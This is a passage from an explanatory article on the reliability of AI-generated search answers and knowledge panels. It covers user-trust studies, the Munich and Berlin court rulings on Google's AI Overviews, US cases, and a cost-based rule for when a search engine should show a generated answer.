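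About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, and people whose extension had removed it clicked 0.61, so the overviews reduced clicks by 38%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The reduction is 39.8% in a June revision of the paper, according to PPC Land.

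The group without overviews reported that search was just as satisfying and information just as easy to find. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode for every search, but many members dropped out or installed other software to get around the extension. Those who stayed clicked through to websites even less than the control group.

Neither study recorded whether the answers were right or whether anyone noticed a mistake. Still, the click rates limit how many readers can catch a mistake by checking the sources. If 10,000 people see an overview with a false sentence and behave like Pew's participants, about 100 will open a cited page, and some will choose a page that doesn't cover the sentence. People may well click more when an answer looks odd, but a wrong year usually looks as plausible as the right one.

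### Trust in links and confidence cues

Links can make an answer more believable even to people who never open them. Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a large, representative US sample. On average, participants trusted generated answers less than traditional search results. Adding links and citations to the generated answers raised trust, even when the links were wrong or invented.

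Li and Aral also highlighted parts of the answers to show how confident the model was. This made participants less willing to trust and share the answers, whether the confidence shown was high or low.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had more success with highlighting in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). Their participants researched products with either a language-model search tool or a traditional search engine. Those using the model worked faster and chose about as well when its information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. A second experiment used colours to mark text that might be incorrect, and participants who saw the colours spotted many more errors and made better decisions.

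These findings are compatible because a warning can help people find an error and also make them doubt true statements. Whether the warning helps overall depends on how often the answers are wrong and how well the colours match the errors. If nine in ten answers on a page are right, a cue that lowers trust in all of them mostly lowers trust in correct answers.

Researchers have studied knowledge panels much less than generated answers. They appear not to have run an experiment that shows people right and wrong panels, with and without a source, to measure how many they believe. The results for generated answers may not apply to panels, because a panel usually shows only a value, which gives readers fewer details that might seem wrong, and it may have no link to make the value look better supported.

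When errors of either kind have become public, the people who noticed often already knew the truth. Users could see that Sam Altman was alive when his knowledge panel gave a date of death, and companies have found false claims about themselves in AI Overviews. An error about an obscure subject may not be seen by anyone who knows enough to recognize it.

### Correcting a stored fact

Anyone can report a mistake in a knowledge panel through its feedback link. People and organisations that have verified their identity with Google can also suggest changes to their own panels. If Google accepts a correction, it only has to change one value. If reporting the mistake to Google doesn't work, someone can try to correct the source instead, which may take only minutes if it is Wikipedia or Wikidata.

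The mistake can come back, though. If Google corrects a birth year in its graph but the website that supplied the wrong year doesn't change, Google's software will find the wrong year again the next time it collects facts from that site. The wrong year may then replace the corrected one unless the system gives the correction priority.

Google does not appear to publish how many reports it receives about panels or how quickly it acts on them. It removed Altman's date of death within hours. That is probably close to the fastest a correction gets, since he runs one of the world's best-known companies and journalists were already writing about the error.

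### Correcting a generated answer

A generated answer has no stored value to change. Google lets users rate an AI Overview, describe what is wrong with it, and submit legal complaints through an online form. A judgment of the Regional Court of Munich I, LG München I (2026), describes in unusual detail what happened when two companies complained.

One was a Munich publishing house that sells its books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other was its subsidiary, which publishes on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, a search that Google's autocomplete had suggested, combining the shop's name with the German word for "scam", produced an overview that began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices, lured people into subscriptions without their knowledge and often changed its name. It also included advice not to pay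 unjustified demands. An overview six days later added a claim about unexpected bills after phone calls.

Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning about another business. The article did not mention the publishers, who had no connection with that business. The model seems to have treated two companies as one, as models sometimes do with people who share a name.

The judgment records what followed:

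- **2 February** The publishers' lawyers send Google a formal demand, by letter and by email. Google replies that it cannot process complaints sent to that email address and refers them to its online form, which they then use.
- **10 February** A search still produces an overview that is much the same in important respects.
- **24 February** Google asks for more information.
- **23 April** The court hears the case.
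- **28 May** The court orders Google to stop making most of the statements.

The overviews changed at some point before the hearing, and newer ones included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. Google said machine learning had revised the text, so it's unclear whether the complaint had any effect. Google was still asking questions 22 days after the first letter, though one case can't show how long it usually takes to handle a complaint.

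The false connection existed only in the overview, so the publishers could not have solved the problem by having the source corrected. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the law firm's article was wrong about the business it described.

It is also hard to tell when such an error is gone, because the text changes from one search to the next. Google argued that the court did not need to act because the disputed text no longer appeared. The court replied that Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, and that the algorithms might produce the statements again. The law firm SKW Schwarz makes the same point in its commentary on the case.

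Blocking overviews for a particular query, as Google did with some liver-test searches, is more reliable, but overviews can still appear when the query is worded differently. A new model might remove many errors at once, but it would probably add others, and Google would have to test many wordings to check whether a specific claim was gone.

### Why the Munich court held Google liable

The main legal question was whether Google had made the statements itself or had only helped readers find what other people had written. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law has long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which contribute to a violation of someone's rights without committing it. A search engine in that position is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, while a direct interferer is liable even without notice.

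Google argued that an AI Overview automatically displays other people's information, so the lighter rule should apply. It added that the complaints had not revealed an obvious violation, because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other business. It also presented customer reviews and forum posts in which people complained about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment demands and name changes.

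LG München I treated the overviews as Google's own content. The AI had answered the query with "Yes", arranged the material under its own headings and added advice. Most importantly, it had included statements that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and was the only party with any influence over its algorithms.

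Google's lawyers also argued that readers can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court answered that being able to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it. It compared an overview to a newspaper headline, which can make a publisher liable if readers can understand it without turning to the article inside. It added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Pew's browsing data show that people rarely open the links, since participants opened a cited page on only 1% of visits. According to The Decoder, Google repeated after the ruling that people can "dig deeper and verify".

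Finally, the court argued that some people would otherwise have no remedy. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because its article had made no claim about them. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

Some of the statements may nevertheless have been true. The publishers gave a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other business, and Google offered no real evidence against it. But for other claims, such as that the shop ignored letters, the court put the burden of proof on Google, and reviews by unknown customers were not enough. The judgment therefore establishes only that Google could not prove these claims, not that they were false.

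The larger company won on eight of the ten statements it had complained about. The court refused to prohibit a claim that the company worked with a debt collector, because this was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. It also refused to prohibit a claim about selling subscriptions by dubious means and collecting debts, because it found that neither overview contained that claim. The screenshot in the judgment does end with almost those words, but they describe "a known scheme" rather than the company.

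Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, which the court declined to limit to Germany. The order is an interim injunction rather than a final judgment. A Google spokesperson told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that the company disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. There appears to be no appeal decision yet, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (2026) lists the injunction as in force.

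### Earlier German law on links and suggested searches

The Munich judges had to explain why they were not following two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

In 2018 the Federal Court ruled that a search engine need not check whether the pages it links to are lawful. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and that an operator has no contact with the pages' writers and can't investigate what they wrote. LG München I found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews, because people could already find their way around the internet with links, and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. Google had not made that comparison even after the publishers complained.

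The audit in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used software to make such comparisons on a large scale. Such a check could probably have caught the false connection with the other business, though not a false claim copied from a cited page.

In its 2013 decision on autocomplete, the Federal Court accepted that suggested searches are Google's own content, since its software forms the word combinations, but held that Google normally becomes liable only after it learns of a possible violation. The Munich court reasoned that an overview clearly goes further because it answers a question instead of only suggesting one.

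The judges accepted that Google might have to check an overview only after someone points out a problem. This made no difference to the outcome, because the publishers had done so twice. But the court would not limit the duty to obvious violations, so a company that received a complaint would have to investigate it properly.

### The opposite result in Berlin

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, the Regional Court of Berlin II decided in favour of a search engine's Dublin-based operator (LG Berlin II, 2026). A company from a perfume group had sued the operator over the engine's AI overviews and AI Mode. When users searched for imitations of well-known fragrances, the answers named the company's brands and linked to sites selling cheaper alternatives.

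The Berlin court saw the generated text as a "new search result format" that gathers content from other websites, The Decoder reported. It found that the operator had no "decisive influence" over the answers' content, and that an average user would recognise them as a collection of other people's information. The court rejected the trade mark and unfair competition claims, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*.

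The perfume company objected to the use of its brand names, and the information in the answers was already on other sites. In the Munich case, the most damaging statement was not in the answer's sources. A later court could reconcile the two results by holding a search engine responsible for whatever its answer adds to the sources. The engine would then be liable for what citation researchers call unsupported claims, while the website would remain responsible for a false claim that the engine repeated accurately.

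However, the Munich judgment also made Google responsible for claims that may have come from customer reviews, because the AI had reworded them. On that reasoning, almost any paraphrase could count as Google's own statement. The two courts also disagree about how people read an overview, and the factual differences between the cases do not resolve that disagreement.

### Other German cases

Vetrugno describes the German rulings as converging, but he leaves out Berlin. He cites a Hamburg court, which in September 2025 applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which on 12 May 2026 found a similar duty under unfair competition law.

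A Frankfurt case from September 2025 is weaker support. A group of doctors objected to an overview about penis enlargement because it misdescribed part of the operation, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*. They argued under competition law that they had lost visitors because of the error. The court rejected their application because it found the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, PPC Land reported. It thought a false overview might unlawfully obstruct a business, but did not need to decide that question.

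The Federal Court of Justice may settle some of this in the Hamm case, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal. The Munich case cannot reach the Federal Court in its present form, because German interim proceedings end at the higher regional court.

### Snippets and generated answers in US courts

American law starts from a strong protection for search engines. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied it to a search snippet that ran together two neighbouring entries in a list of Texas court cases. The snippet made it look as if a man named Colin O'Kroley had been involved in a case of indecency with a child, when his case was only the next one on the list. The court held that Google was immune because the words came from another website and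 Google had only shortened them.

That snippet would have misled readers in much the same way as the Munich overviews. The legal difference is that Google copied O'Kroley's snippet, whereas a language model composes its own sentences, so it is much harder to argue that somebody else provided them. Technology companies could also try to defend themselves under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. An opinion article in Live Science notes that OpenAI has claimed this protection for ChatGPT, and recommends the Munich approach as a model for US courts. The Munich court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because an algorithm had produced the text, which did not reflect any person's convictions.

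Knowledge panels fall between copied and generated text, and there appears to be no comparable ruling on one. A panel that repeats a false date from Wikipedia adds nothing to its source, which would favour the search engine. But if the panel doesn't name Wikipedia, readers have little reason to think the claim comes from anyone other than Google.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the first major US defamation case about a chatbot. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit in 2023, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and did not publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company had warned users about mistakes and partly because Walters had not shown that the company was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. The Munich court took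 the opposite view of what readers can be expected to check. It also did not need to find fault, because German law does not require it for an order to stop making a statement.

Other US suits concern search more directly. Jeffery Battle, who runs an aerospace business, sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing had conflated him with a similarly named man who had a terrorism-related conviction. A federal court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so there was no public ruling on whether Microsoft was liable. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over AI Overviews that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta that April over false statements by its chatbot and settled in August. He sued Google in October over statements generated by its models.

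## When a search engine should show a generated answer

Courts set damages for a wrong answer only after it has appeared and somebody has sued. For every query, a search engine has to weigh the risk of an error in advance and choose between a generated answer, a stored fact and a list of links.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the reader, a wrong one costs c points, and showing no answer scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, showing it earns on average

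p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when

p > c/(1 + c)

so the engine should show an answer if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), and otherwise leave it out.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Minimum chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for benchmarks, but they start with the threshold t and derive the penalty, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake.

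The harm from a wrong answer, c, depends on the question. It might be 1 or less for the year a film came out, but in the hundreds for the dose of a medicine. Dong's requirement that Google's Knowledge Graph be 99% accurate would correspond to a c of 99 if every fact had to meet it.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a knowledge graph can answer 40% of the questions people ask, and 98% of its answers are right. A language model answers every question and is right 91% of the time. Out of 100 questions, the graph gets 39.2 right and 0.8 wrong, and the model gets 91 right and 9 wrong.

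At c = 9, the graph's average score is 0.392 − 9 × 0.008 = 0.32, and the model's is 0.91 − 9 × 0.09 = 0.10. The engine could also use the graph for queries the graph can answer and the model for the rest.

| What the engine shows | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer every time | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| The graph's answer, otherwise nothing | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| The graph's answer, otherwise the model's (91% right on those questions) | 0.88 | 0.38 |
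| The graph's answer, otherwise the model's (87% right on those questions) | 0.83 | 0.14 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer, c, is small, coverage matters most, and the model alone scores more than twice as much as the graph alone. It stays ahead until c reaches about 6.3. At c = 9, using both is best if the model keeps its 91% accuracy on the questions the graph can't answer. If its accuracy on those questions drops to 87%, each answer it adds loses 0.3 points on average, and the engine would do better to show no answer for them.

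That drop would be easy to miss, because a model that is right on 97% of the questions the graph can answer and 87% of the rest still averages 91%. The pattern is plausible because graphs have more facts about well-known entities, and models tend to do better on those. The combined system would be right on 91.4% of all questions, but the 90% threshold applies to each answer the engine might add. The graph's accurate answers don't make the model's less accurate ones any safer to show.

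### Confidence in individual answers

Average accuracy doesn't show how accuracy varies between questions. Suppose the same model is right on 99% of one half of the questions and 83% of the other half. Showing every answer at c = 9 still scores 0.10. Showing only the answers to the easier half scores 0.45, which is higher than the scores for the graph alone and both combinations in the table. The score improves because the engine can estimate the model's accuracy for each query, even though the model itself is no more accurate.

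A search engine can estimate how likely a generated answer is to be right by asking the model how confident it is, or by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives its most common answer. Wei and colleagues tried both methods on OpenAI's 2024 models in their work on SimpleQA. The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it. Repetition worked better, especially for o1-preview, where the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched the chance that it was right.

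Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, which would be expensive for a search engine. Repeating a question also can't reveal an error the model makes every time. In Omar and colleagues' test on research papers, ChatGPT usually had the same outcome in all three attempts but was seldom right.

A search company can correct overconfident estimates if they still rank answers in the right order. It can have people grade a sample of answers at each confidence level. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, the company can treat 95% as 80%. Google's researchers adjusted Knowledge Vault's scores in much the same way. The adjustment may fail on new kinds of questions. The company also has to repeat the grading when it changes its model.

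Search complicates the estimate because a page that looks relevant can make a model more likely to answer without making the answer right. Dividing a system's right answers by its wrong ones gives the highest c at which its answers are still worth showing. In Yang and colleagues' 2024 test, that figure was 2.5 for GPT-4 Turbo without web pages and 1.3 with five pages. In Oumi's February 2026 test, AI Overviews were 91% accurate on questions that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, which gives a figure of about 10.

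Search companies have published little about how they estimate confidence. Google says it trained the AI Mode model with rewards for statements "it knows are more likely to be accurate", but it does not appear to have published how often answers at a given confidence level are right. Hu and colleagues' audit suggests that Google's filter is useful but incomplete, since it hid some poor overviews but left many that conflicted with the featured snippet. The chatbots in the EBU's 2025 test declined only 0.5% of questions, so they seem to have had hardly any filter.

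A long answer also needs more confidence in each claim than a short one. The average overview in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* contained about 13 claims. If errors were independent, each claim would need a 99.2% chance of being right for the overview to have a 90% chance of being error-free. An engine could instead apply the rule to each claim and cut the doubtful ones, as long as the remaining text still makes sense.

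### When Google shows an AI Overview

Google has two main conditions for showing an AI Overview. Its systems must assign high confidence to the quality of the response, and the overview must add something to what the results page already offers. These conditions roughly match the two sides of the decision rule, which are the chance that the answer is right and the value of leaving it out. Google has not attached numbers to either condition, so an outsider can't work out how heavily it weighs an error.

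Google tries to keep overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. For questions about health or money, Google holds the sources that support an overview to a higher standard. AI Mode responds to far more queries, but it can show links or existing search features instead when confidence is low, or when a query suggests that someone may be at risk of self-harm.

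According to PPC Land, Google's advertising documentation describes the queries that trigger overviews as having no single right answer. That would leave questions such as when a person was born to the Knowledge Graph. It would also make the decision rule harder to apply, because it is less clear what counts as a right answer to "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

The activation rate, the share of queries that produce an overview, gives some idea of what Google does in practice. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* recorded these rates for trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026:

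| Type of query | Queries | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55,393 | 13.7% |
| Not phrased as a question | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Phrased as a question | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Beginning with "how" | 535 | 84.3% |
| Beginning with "when" | 431 | 72.6% |
| Beginning with "who" | 353 | 47.9% |
| About health | 278 | 26.6% |
| About politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |

Open-ended questions triggered overviews most often, as Google's documentation would suggest, but overviews also appeared for nearly half of the "who" questions and almost three-quarters of the "when" questions. Many of these questions presumably had one right answer. Some of those answers may not have been in any knowledge graph, because trending "when" questions are often about upcoming events. The study doesn't report how often a knowledge panel appeared for the same queries.

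Just over half of the queries were about sport, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any particular subject. The health figure is based on only 74 overviews, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 32%. The health figure also depends heavily on how people phrase their searches. In 2025, Hu and colleagues got overviews for 84% of their queries about baby care and pregnancy, and most of those queries were questions.

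Google's caution about breaking news is hard to see in the data. On 2 April, when the Artemis II mission launched, the activation rate was 32.1%, more than twice the average. On 16 March, the day after the Oscars, it was 22.3%. People may have been asking for background that was safe to summarise, such as how long a flight to the Moon takes, but facts were also changing quickly on those days.

Across 19 subjects, the study found no significant relationship between how often overviews appeared and how well their claims were supported, although politics had a low rate of overviews and high support. With only 19 subjects, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. A supported claim can also be false, so the result can't show whether Google's confidence estimates are accurate.

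These rates may already be out of date. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that for most of that month, overviews appeared on about 27% of the branded searches the company tracked. The share jumped to 90.5% on 27 September and stayed above 80%. DemandSphere sells search tracking and followed only a set of brand names, but a jump of that size suggests that Google can change its policy overnight.

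### Withdrawing overviews on health

Google also removes overviews after complaints. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google had withdrawn them for two queries, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both searches showed short excerpts from ordinary results instead.

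Excerpts aren't necessarily safer, because an excerpt from a medical page can omit the same caveats about age, sex and ethnicity that the overviews did. But readers can see that an excerpt comes from one page, and may be more inclined to open that page for the rest.

Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances. Even if the clinicians were right, true numbers can mislead people who ask questions like these, so an engine that counts only false statements as errors will set p too high for them.

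Blocking particular phrases is also a poor way to apply the decision rule. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the liver queries could still trigger overviews. Rewording a question doesn't change how likely an error is or how much harm it could do, so an overview that is too risky for one version is probably too risky for the others. A Google spokesperson said the company acts when overviews lack context but does not comment on individual removals, so it is hard to tell how many it has made.

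A warning is a compromise between showing an answer and withholding it. It can reduce the harm from an error if people see it before they act. Google says it tells people in its overviews when to seek expert advice. But in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reports The Guardian's criticism that the company doesn't make its safety warnings prominent enough.

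The value of c is largely guesswork. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, points out that when someone is harmed after following AI advice, no record exists outside the platform, users have no way to report the harm, and independent researchers can't measure it. So nobody can say whether c for a liver-test query should be 9, which puts the threshold at 90%, or 900, which puts it at 99.9%.

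Liver UK (2026) and other health charities, including Macmillan and Cancer Research UK, asked the British government in November for safety standards for AI-generated health information, but not for a ban. They want answers based on trusted UK sources and monitoring of the effects on patients. This monitoring would help estimate c.

### Combining a graph with a model

A search engine can combine a graph's accuracy with a model's ability to handle ordinary language by using the model only to translate the question into a graph query, then showing the reader the stored value. Xu and colleagues' WikiSP tries this before falling back on GPT-3. The model can still pick the wrong entity or property, but it can't invent a value, and the engine can detect from an empty result that the graph has nothing to show.

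In another design, the graph supplies facts and the model writes the answer from them. Google's DataGemma models, released in 2024, do this with Data Commons, Google's public knowledge graph of statistics. In one version, the model writes queries about the question, the software fetches the matching tables, and a language model writes an answer from them. AI Overviews do something similar with live weather data.

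The other version of DataGemma works more like checking a draft. As the model writes, it adds a query beside each statistic, and the software looks up the figure in Data Commons. If the draft puts a state's unemployment rate at 5% and Data Commons has 4.2%, the software can show the reader 4.2%. This works well for statistics, which have a place, a date and a unit that software can match. But if the query retrieves the figure for the wrong year, the check can replace a correct number with a wrong one.

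Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, measured how much graph facts help with longer answers. Their test, OKGQA, started with 850 questions, such as why Richard Nixon chose to resign in 1974, that a language model had written from templates. No single triple answers a question like that. For each question, software collected the DBpedia triples within two links of its entities, cut them from about 8,200 to 152 on average, and selected the most relevant for the model to use.

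A grading model then split each answer into separate claims and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. It repeated the check with Google Search, which covers more sources. GPT-4o had these results:

| Information given to GPT-4o | Supported by Wikipedia | Supported by search results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| Separate triples | 72.5% | 89.2% |
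| Chains of linked triples | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| A connected piece of the graph | 75.3% | 90.8% |

Graph facts cut the share of unsupported claims almost in half by either measure. Wikipedia passages did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from giving the model any outside information. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step without outside information did not help (54.3% on the Wikipedia check). Graph facts also helped smaller models a lot. With chains of triples, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 45.1% to 65.4%, well above GPT-4o on its own.

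The test's design favours the graph. DBpedia could help with every question, and its facts come from Wikipedia, which the main check also used. The models are also two years old, and a current one would need less help with famous people and events. Google does not appear to have published how much the Knowledge Graph improves the accuracy of AI Mode.

### What happens when the graph is wrong

Sui and colleagues also corrupted the graph by deleting triples, connecting them to the wrong entity, swapping the properties of two triples, or replacing a property with a similar but incorrect one. They then raised the share of altered triples step by step and graded the new answers.

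When more than about half of the triples had been altered, answers written with separate triples or chains were less accurate than answers from step-by-step reasoning without the graph. Replacing properties did more damage, and the graph reliably helped only when up to about 40% of the triples had been altered. Connected pieces of the graph were less affected, perhaps because the intact triples around an altered one gave the model some context.

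A search engine's graph is unlikely to be half wrong, so the result is encouraging for long answers, where one bad triple affects one claim among many. It is less reassuring for a question about a single fact. If Google's graph wrongly gives a date of death for Sam Altman, a model that relies on the graph will repeat it, even if the other triples are accurate. Random changes are also easier for a model to disregard than a vandal's edit, which is written to look plausible.

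Software that checks a draft against a graph also has to match names, and it can pick the wrong entity. In *GOFAI meets Generative AI*, this error caused nearly all the apparent contradictions between a model's facts and Wikidata. An engine that deleted every contradicted claim would have deleted mostly claims it hadn't properly checked. An engine should also keep any claim the graph doesn't mention.

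Disagreement can still be a useful warning. In the invented example, suppose the graph and the model make mistakes independently. Both would be wrong on only 0.18% of the questions they both answer (0.02 × 0.09), so an answer they agree on would very likely be correct. When they disagree, the graph would be right only a little over 80% of the time. At c = 9 that is below the threshold, so the engine should show neither answer, even though the graph is 98% accurate overall.

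The knowledge graph's mistakes and the model's are often not independent. If both took a date from the same Wikipedia article, their agreement doesn't make the date more likely to be right. An engine would need to track where each fact came from before it could treat agreement as confirmation.

### The case for showing answers widely

Many searches can't be answered with a triple from a knowledge graph, such as why a cake sank, which of two phone contracts suits a particular person or how to get rid of weeds. Mistakes on many of these questions do little harm and are soon noticed, so even a moderately accurate model would pass the test. An engine that required 99% accuracy for every question would withhold many useful answers to prevent a few harmless errors.

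Generated answers have substantial benefits even for health questions. Menczer lists plain-language explanations, availability at any hour, and better access for people who face language or literacy barriers. Someone who can't follow a medical page gains little from a search engine that only links to it.

The decision rule so far also treats showing nothing as neutral, although the reader still has a page of links. Some people will find the right answer there, and others will come away with a wrong one. Let q be the chance that a reader ends up with the right answer from the links, r the chance of ending up with a wrong one, and e the cost of the extra effort. The engine should then show its answer when

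p − c(1 − p) > q − cr − e

Suppose c = 9 and e = 0.05, which are again invented numbers. If 75% of readers get the right answer from the links and 15% get a wrong one, the threshold for showing the generated answer falls from 90% to 83.5%, so the model that was right on 87% of the remaining questions would be worth showing after all. If 87% of readers get the right answer from the links and only 3% get a wrong one, the threshold rises to 95.5%, and even a model that is right 91% of the time should not be shown.

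The argument for showing generated answers widely depends partly on how often ordinary results mislead people. The closest evidence is about the quality of the pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms supplied 49.9% of the links on the first page of results, but only 14.2% of the overviews' citations. For health, the figures were 26.7% and 10.7%. Of the websites the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page, so readers would otherwise have missed them. These websites were slightly more credible than the rest.

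That advantage disappears for people who read only the top few results, which are at least as credible as the overviews' sources. Credibility scores apply to whole websites, so they don't measure how often a page gives a wrong answer. A credible site can be a poor source for a question it doesn't address, and an overview can misrepresent a good source.

Evidence is mixed on how much effort overviews save. Google says that people who use them search more and are more satisfied with their results, but people who like the feature may simply use it more. In Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, people without overviews were just as satisfied and found information just as easily. If that holds for most searches, e is small, and the case for an overview depends on whether it leaves people better informed.

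Researchers could use Agarwal and Sen's method to test directly whether overviews correct more mistakes than they cause, and on which subjects. They would remove overviews for a random half of the participants, as in the original experiment, then ask everyone the questions they had searched for and compare the shares of right and wrong beliefs in the two groups.
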